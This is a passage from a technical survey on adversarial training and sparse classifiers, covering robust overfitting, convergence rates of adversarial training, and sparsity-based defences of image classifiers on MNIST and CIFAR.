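The signal in these examples has constant strength. If the signal is sometimes close to zero, the limit of adversarial training can fit a lot of noise, just as the L1 max-margin classifier does. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and the label is always the sign of the first coordinate, so the true weight vector is (1, 0, …, 0). The main simulation uses 1,000 training points with 8,000 coordinates each, and ε is 0.1.

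They trained logistic regression on the worst perturbations and added a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖₂². As the penalty goes to zero, the solution approaches the robust L2 max-margin classifier, which gradient descent also approaches without a penalty. This classifier had clearly higher robust error on new points than one trained with a well-chosen penalty. Weakening the penalty continued to raise that error long after robust accuracy on the training points had reached 100 per cent. Stopping gradient descent early also lowered the robust error. Early stopping and a well-chosen penalty both reduced the error without an attack as well.

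Label noise is the usual explanation for such overfitting, but these data had none. The attack can introduce something similar, though, because a perturbation of 0.1 can push a point across the true boundary while its label stays the same. This is possible for about 8 per cent of points, the share of standard normal values within 0.1 of zero. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with perturbations that could not change w\*·x, where w\* is the true weight vector. With this w\*, the perturbations couldn't change the first coordinate. The robust error was about the same as before, and the penalty still helped, so perturbed points on the wrong side of the boundary were not the cause.

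They always measured robust error with this restricted attack, so the true classifier's robust error is zero. Under the unrestricted attack used elsewhere in these examples, it would be 8 per cent.

An approximate calculation for the same setting, not taken from the paper, shows how large the effect can be. It uses the comparison method for Gaussian matrices and takes the limit of a very strong ridge penalty.

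| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under the restricted attack at 0.1 | L1 norm divided by L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 41% | Nearly 100% | 69 |
| Adversarial training to the limit | About 7% | Over 25% | 4 to 5 |
| Adversarial training with a very strong ridge penalty | About 2% | About 3% | 1.15 |
| True weights | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Adversarial training improves greatly on the support vector machine even at the limit. The strong penalty then removes most of the remaining error.

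### The L1/L2 ratio as an explanation

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the ridge penalty helps by making the weights sparser (a smaller ratio of L1 to L2 norm), which keeps typical points farther from the boundary. In their simulations, this ratio and the robust error rose and fell together as the penalty changed.

The L2 penalty makes the weights sparse here, although on its own it favours dense ones. A proposed explanation is that the penalty changes which training points matter. A strong penalty keeps w small, so all margins are close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear. Minimizing the loss then means maximizing the average margin under attack for a given L2 norm, and the solution is again the soft-thresholded average of the yᵢxᵢ. In this setting, the noise entries of the average have a standard deviation of 0.032, so a threshold of 0.1 removes all but about a dozen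 of the 7,999.

With a weak penalty, the points with the smallest margins dominate the loss, and fitting them requires putting weight on the noise, as it does for the L1 max-margin classifier. In 8,000 dimensions, 1,000 random points are nearly orthogonal, so raising one point's margin does little to raise the others', and the weights become denser.

The same reasoning suggests why early stopping works, although Donhauser and colleagues leave a formal proof to future work. When w starts at zero and the steps are tiny, a weight can leave zero only if its entry in the average exceeds ε. Training therefore starts in the direction of the thresholded average and moves away from it as the small-margin points begin to dominate the gradient.

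They did prove exact formulas for both kinds of error as n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio, with ε shrinking as 1/√d. The formulas contain the solution of a small optimization problem that has no simple closed form. They solved it numerically and found that the regularized classifier had the lower error, and simulations with 1,000 points followed the predicted curves. The overfitting result is therefore better supported than its proposed cause, which rests on the approximation above and on simulations.

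### When ε is too large to withstand

In the same experiments, flipping a moderate share of the training labels surprisingly reduced the robust error when training used no penalty. With enough wrong labels, no classifier can match the given label at every perturbed training point, so the loss no longer goes to zero and gradient descent doesn't approach a max-margin classifier. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding label noise, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better. They report a similar effect from unrestricted perturbations with a large ε.

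Li and colleagues report that when ε is above ε\*, the loss has a finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus an L1 penalty. From the factorized loss, the penalty's coefficient is ε times the average ordinary loss at that minimizer.

This can be an advantage on data with points near the boundary. In the earlier example with 100 training points and 10,000 noise coordinates, the signal is a standard normal variable. The L1 max-margin classifier has a training radius of about 0.37 and an error rate of 10 per cent, and adversarial training approaches this classifier as ε rises to 0.37. At ε = 0.6, the classifier that minimises the adversarial exponential loss uses only the signal coordinate in more than 99 per cent of training sets, according to an approximate calculation. It then makes no errors on unperturbed new points, although an attack of size 0.6 makes it misclassify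 about 45 per cent of its training points.

Only a limited range of ε is useful. The average of yᵢxᵢ has a signal entry of about 0.80, and once ε exceeds every entry of this average, the adversarial training loss is minimized at w = 0. Raising ε only while training accuracy under attack remains perfect would never reach 0.6, and going far beyond 0.6 would produce a classifier that learns nothing. Measuring robust accuracy on held-out data at the attack size of interest would reveal both problems.

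### Faster convergence against a Euclidean attacker

Adversarial training can approach its limit much faster than ordinary gradient descent does, at least for Euclidean attacks. For these attacks, the penalty inside the loss is ε‖w‖₂, and the limit is the ordinary support vector machine whenever ε is below that classifier's Euclidean radius γ.

Adversarial training converges faster to the support vector machine's direction because it makes w longer. After t steps, the smallest margin under attack is roughly log t. Near the limit this margin is (γ − ε)‖w‖₂, so ‖w‖₂ is roughly log t/(γ − ε), which increases with ε. Li and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition on the support vectors, the part of w that points away from the support vector machine's direction stays bounded, so its share of w shrinks as w grows. If γ is known and ε is set just below it, with a gap that depends on the planned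 number of steps T, the remaining error is of order 1/√T up to logarithms, compared with 1/log T without perturbations.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) independently reached a similar conclusion. To guarantee a Euclidean margin of ε, adversarial training with gradient steps needs a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), while plain gradient descent may need exponentially many. The paper also showed that if each round adds new perturbed points and then fits an arbitrary separator to everything collected so far, instead of taking gradient steps, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

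Li and colleagues proved only logarithmic convergence for L-infinity attacks. They tested this case on four points in two dimensions, for which the support vector machine and the adversarial limit both have the weights (0, 1). The experiment therefore tests convergence but can't show a change from dense to sparse weights.

### Large constant steps

The L-infinity theorem by Li and colleagues also requires very small steps. According to Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, the allowed size shrinks exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice removed this restriction for logistic regression. They proved that gradient descent approaches the same robust L2 max-margin classifier with any constant step size, and that the distance between the two directions after t steps is at most of order

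ln ln t / ln t.

They also gave a dataset on which the distance shrinks at exactly this rate, so no better general bound is possible. It has two points with label +1, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and ε is 0.25. For positive weights, the attack moves the points to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), and the direction of the weights converges to (1, 0). The first weight grows as 4 ln t. The second point keeps raising the second weight, but its influence decays as that weight grows, so the second weight grows only as 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first is about 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion.

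Weak coordinates like those in the exact example can keep the loss from falling smoothly during training. When ε is larger than a weak coordinate, that coordinate's weight should go to zero. But the gradient of |wⱼ| doesn't shrink near zero, so a fixed step overshoots and the weight jumps back and forth across zero. Thousands of these weights together add a large amount to the L1 norm, though one alone is harmless.

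The exact example shows this with ε = 0.02 and a step size of 1. The logistic loss under attack is 0.693 when all weights are zero, then 0.698, 0.323, 0.508 and 0.265 after the first four steps. At the third step, every weak weight jumps from almost zero to about 0.008. This raises the L1 norm from 1.2 to 84, which lets the attack reduce the margin by a further 1.65, more than the larger weights add.

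Feng and Paudice turned this into a general negative result. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever constant step size one chooses. The dataset is a single point,

(2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² weak coordinates.

With small steps, the first weight doesn't grow enough in T steps, and with large steps, the oscillating weak weights outweigh its contribution. When training continues indefinitely on the same point, the loss also rises infinitely often. Without an attack, earlier work cited in the paper shows that the loss eventually decreases at every step, and that a suitably large step size can reduce it to order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors.

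The result rules out a convergence rate that holds for all datasets at once. On a fixed dataset, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t. The construction is extreme, since T = 100 already requires 1.6 billion weak coordinates, and it applies to gradient descent with a constant step size. Coordinate descent on the same point would change only the first weight, so it would never start the oscillation.

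## Sparse classifiers on image data, 2018 to 2025

Most of the examples so far used artificial data with known signal coordinates. For real images, nobody knows in advance whether a few pixels carry most of the information about the label, so only experiments can show whether sparsity helps. The experiments below made a classifier's inputs, weights or features sparse. None of them used the L1 max-margin classifier itself, so they test the general idea behind it, not the theorems.

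### Keeping the largest coefficients of each digit

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) made the inputs sparse but left the classifier dense. They represented each MNIST digit in a wavelet basis, which describes an image as a sum of small wave-like patterns at different positions and scales. They kept the 2 per cent of coefficients with the largest absolute values, about 16 of 784, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish 3s from 7s in the simplified images.

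The attack used ε = 0.25 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so each pixel could change by up to an eighth of its range.

| | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with 2% of coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attack based on the weights alone | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attack that also accounts for the simplification | 0% | 94.62% |

The radius formula explains the gain. For an image x, let the effective weights Pw be the part of w made up of the patterns that x retains. As long as the attack doesn't change which patterns these are, it can lower the margin by at most ε‖Pw‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₁. If x consists only of retained patterns, its margin without an attack is still y(w·x), so its radius is y(w·x)/‖Pw‖₁.

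Marzi and colleagues proved that, for random independent weights, keeping K of N coefficients reduces the effect of the first attack to about K/N of its original size, or 2 per cent here. The second attack matches the signs of Pw and can do more damage. If the weights are normally distributed, its effect is at most about K/N times the average L1 norm of the retained patterns. A pattern of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 8 × 8 pixels has an L1 norm of 8, which would raise the limit from 2 to 16 per cent. Compact patterns protect better because the attacker's limits apply to pixels, not wavelet coefficients.

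These proofs apply only loosely to the experiment because they assume random weights and an exactly orthonormal basis. Marzi and colleagues used trained weights and a wavelet basis that is only approximately orthonormal.

The 94.62 per cent is also not a worst case. When Marzi and colleagues kept more coefficients, the attack that accounted for the simplification did less damage than the one that ignored it, so it can't have been the best possible attack. It did less damage because it changed which coefficients were largest and so had targeted the wrong patterns. The selection is certain to stay the same only if the smallest retained coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest L1 norm of any pattern. For the 8 × 8 pattern this threshold is 4. They report that the condition roughly held when they kept 1 to 5 per cent of the coefficients. They acknowledge that better iterative attacks would be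 easy to devise for larger fractions, but they didn't discuss them because keeping that many coefficients gives too little protection to be useful.

In a workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), the same group put this step in front of a neural network and reported 84.04 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack tested. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues noted that many earlier preprocessing defences had only made gradients hard to compute, and that attackers defeated them by approximating the gradients. They state that their defence withstands those attacks.

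### Pruning the weights

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, trained linear classifiers on MNIST by logistic regression, then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained. After 16 rounds, 99.74 per cent of the weights were zero, which left a two-digit classifier with only two of its 784 pixel weights.

This procedure would work on the exact example with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones. If each round of retraining ends at the L2 max-margin classifier for the remaining coordinates, the L-infinity radius rises from 0.020 to 0.025 after one round, 0.21 after eight and 0.87 after sixteen.

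On MNIST, the unpruned classifiers were 99.17 per cent accurate at telling 1s from 7s and 92.26 per cent accurate on all ten digits. Guo and colleagues attacked every pruned classifier using its own weights, with ε = 0.1, so the defence did not rely on hiding information from the attacker. For two classes, this attack is exactly the worst perturbation. Accuracy under attack tended to rise as the weights became sparser, until pruning also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. The average Euclidean distance to the boundary hardly changed at first, falling from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning in the two-digit task.

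Guo and colleagues also proved that if two classes are equally common and equally easy to classify, a linear classifier's robust accuracy is at most its average margin on correctly classified inputs times its accuracy, divided by ε‖w‖₁. This upper bound shows that a large L1 norm is harmful, but it can't show that a sparse classifier is robust. It can also be loose. For the support vector machine in the running example, with 100 training points and a signal of ±5, it is about 62 per cent at ε = 0.05, while the actual robust accuracy is 6.5 per cent.

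They then studied neural networks. The table compares two dense MNIST networks with heavily pruned versions from an earlier paper that Guo co-wrote. LeNet-300-100 has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under an L-infinity attack at ε = 0.1 | Average Euclidean change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
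| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Extreme pruning helped one network against L-infinity attacks and hurt the other, and it made both weaker against Euclidean attacks. When Guo and colleagues pruned networks step by step, as they had pruned the linear classifiers, both kinds of robustness improved up to a point and then fell. The same happened when they penalized the hidden units' activity instead of removing weights. In LeNet-300-100, raising the share of inactive units in the last hidden layer from 45 to 76 per cent increased accuracy under attack from 28.6 to 39.9 per cent. With 95 per cent of the units inactive, accuracy under attack dropped to 21.0 per cent, although accuracy on unperturbed images had fallen only from 98.20 to 97.96 per cent.

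The L-infinity attacks on the networks had full access to the pruned model but used a single gradient step. One step is enough for a two-class linear classifier, but a stronger attack on a network may find errors that one step misses, so these accuracies are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues mention two other studies of pruned networks from the same year that reached opposite conclusions from each other.

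### Sparse principal components

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) provide more recent evidence in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along the first r of them. These directions usually involve nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA restricts each direction to a small share of the pixels, about 5 per cent in the MNIST experiments.

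The r directions are the rows of a matrix W. A linear classifier with weights u on the r features is also a linear classifier on the pixels, with weights Wᵀu, so its radius is given by the usual formula, the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. Steunou and colleagues derive this exact radius and its multiclass version.

They argue that sparse directions enlarge the radius because zeros in W reduce the norms of its columns. This doesn't follow from their definitions. Every row of W has Euclidean length 1 in both methods, so setting some entries to zero makes others larger, and the sum of the column norms can rise or fall. For Euclidean attacks, their bound depends on the most that W can stretch a vector. This factor is 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse PCA, so sparsity can't improve it.

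A better argument is based on single features. A direction of length 1 that uses 39 of the 784 pixels has an L1 norm of at most 6.2, while a dense one can reach 28. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift the sparse feature by at most 0.62 and the dense one by up to 2.8. But the classifier combines many features, and about 20 sparse directions can cover the whole image, so Wᵀu can still be dense. Steunou and colleagues point out that the radius also depends on the margin, and that sparsity doesn't guarantee a large one.

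Their experiments used a small nonlinear network on top of the features, so they don't test the exact formula. They kept 100 to 200 components and trained on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. The two methods had almost the same accuracy without an attack. In most tests, the attacker had full access to the projection and the network, including their gradients, and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

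Under a one-step L-infinity attack on MNIST with ε = 0.1, accuracy fell below 80 per cent with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95 per cent with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70 per cent with sparse PCA. The difference was larger under iterative attacks, one of which took 40 gradient steps. On CIFAR images, accuracy also declined more slowly with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA did slightly better under an attack that used only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so hidden gradients are less likely to explain the result.

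### Is sparsity the cause?

Reducing an image to fewer features can improve robustness even when every feature is dense. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) found that a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST gives large weights to many directions along which the images vary very little. The classifier needs large weights to use such small differences, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

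When Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first 80 ordinary (dense) principal components, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 90.6 per cent. The Euclidean change needed to fool the classifier on half the test images rose from 0.16 to 0.95, even though the attacker knew about the defence. The gain was smaller on smartphone motion data, where the change needed for a 90 per cent error rate rose from 0.65 to 0.93. For a neural network, using 40 dense components reduced the success rate of a one-step L-infinity attack with ε = 0.05 from 41.6 to 10.1 per cent.

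*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested this defence with targeted attacks and concluded that it isn't secure against an attacker who knows about it and doesn't help convolutional networks. Bhagoji and colleagues had already found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network, and they claimed only that the defence makes attacks harder.

For linear classifiers, one can separate the two explanations by writing the L-infinity radius as a product:

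y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ = [y(w·x)/‖w‖₂] · [‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁].

The first factor is the Euclidean radius, which rises when the classifier stops relying on large weights to detect small differences. The second rises when the weights are concentrated on fewer pixels. Rescaling the weights changes neither factor, so low sensitivity to input changes is evidence of robustness only if the margin stays large.

The linear pruning experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of sparsity. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks improved while the first factor, the Euclidean distance, stayed nearly constant, so the gain probably came from the second factor. In the experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, the first factor rose almost sixfold with dense components. If the second factor had stayed the same, the L-infinity radius would have risen by the same proportion without any sparsity.

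The results for sparse PCA are harder to explain. Sparse PCA and ordinary PCA kept the same number of components, and ordinary PCA already discards the directions with the least variance, so removing those directions can't easily explain why sparse PCA did better. But sparse PCA also improved robustness to Euclidean attacks, which a change in the second factor alone wouldn't do in a linear classifier.

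A more informative comparison would train linear classifiers on sparse and ordinary components that retain the same share of the variance and give the same accuracy, and report both factors for each. A further test could train the nonlinear network on randomly rotated sparse features. These contain the same information and discard the same directions, but each one depends on many more pixels. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the sparse features themselves, not from which directions were discarded.

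### Sign descent and gradient descent in networks

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether the choice of training algorithm affects the robustness of neural networks, as it does in their linear simulations. They compared gradient descent with sign descent. In the exact example, the classifier trained with sign descent had only about half the L-infinity radius of the one trained with gradient descent.

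The first networks had one hidden layer and learned to distinguish 2s from 7s in small subsets of MNIST. Gradient descent and sign descent both used the full training set at every step, and a ten-step gradient attack generated the perturbed images. Without an attack, the two algorithms performed about equally on new images. With adversarial training at ε = 0.2, both reached 100 per cent accuracy under attack on the training images, but sign descent's accuracy under attack on new images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three random seeds. Late in training, this accuracy fell for gradient descent but not for sign descent.

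With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order reversed and gradient descent did better than sign descent. Its lead was larger with fewer training images or a larger ε. The experiments used only three seeds per setting, and the algorithms needed very different learning rates, 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues compared the networks when the training loss first fell below a set threshold, so the results may partly reflect how far each method had progressed towards its limit.

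Even so, the two reversals mean that the ranking of algorithms in linear models doesn't carry over to networks. One likely reason is that sign descent changes all of a network's parameters by the same amount, but this doesn't change the network's sensitivity to every pixel equally. That sensitivity is a sum of products of parameters from different layers, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. Neither comparison includes coordinate descent, which the linear theory favours against L-infinity attacks. It is too slow for large networks, and Tsilivis and colleagues struggled to run it at large ε even in linear models.
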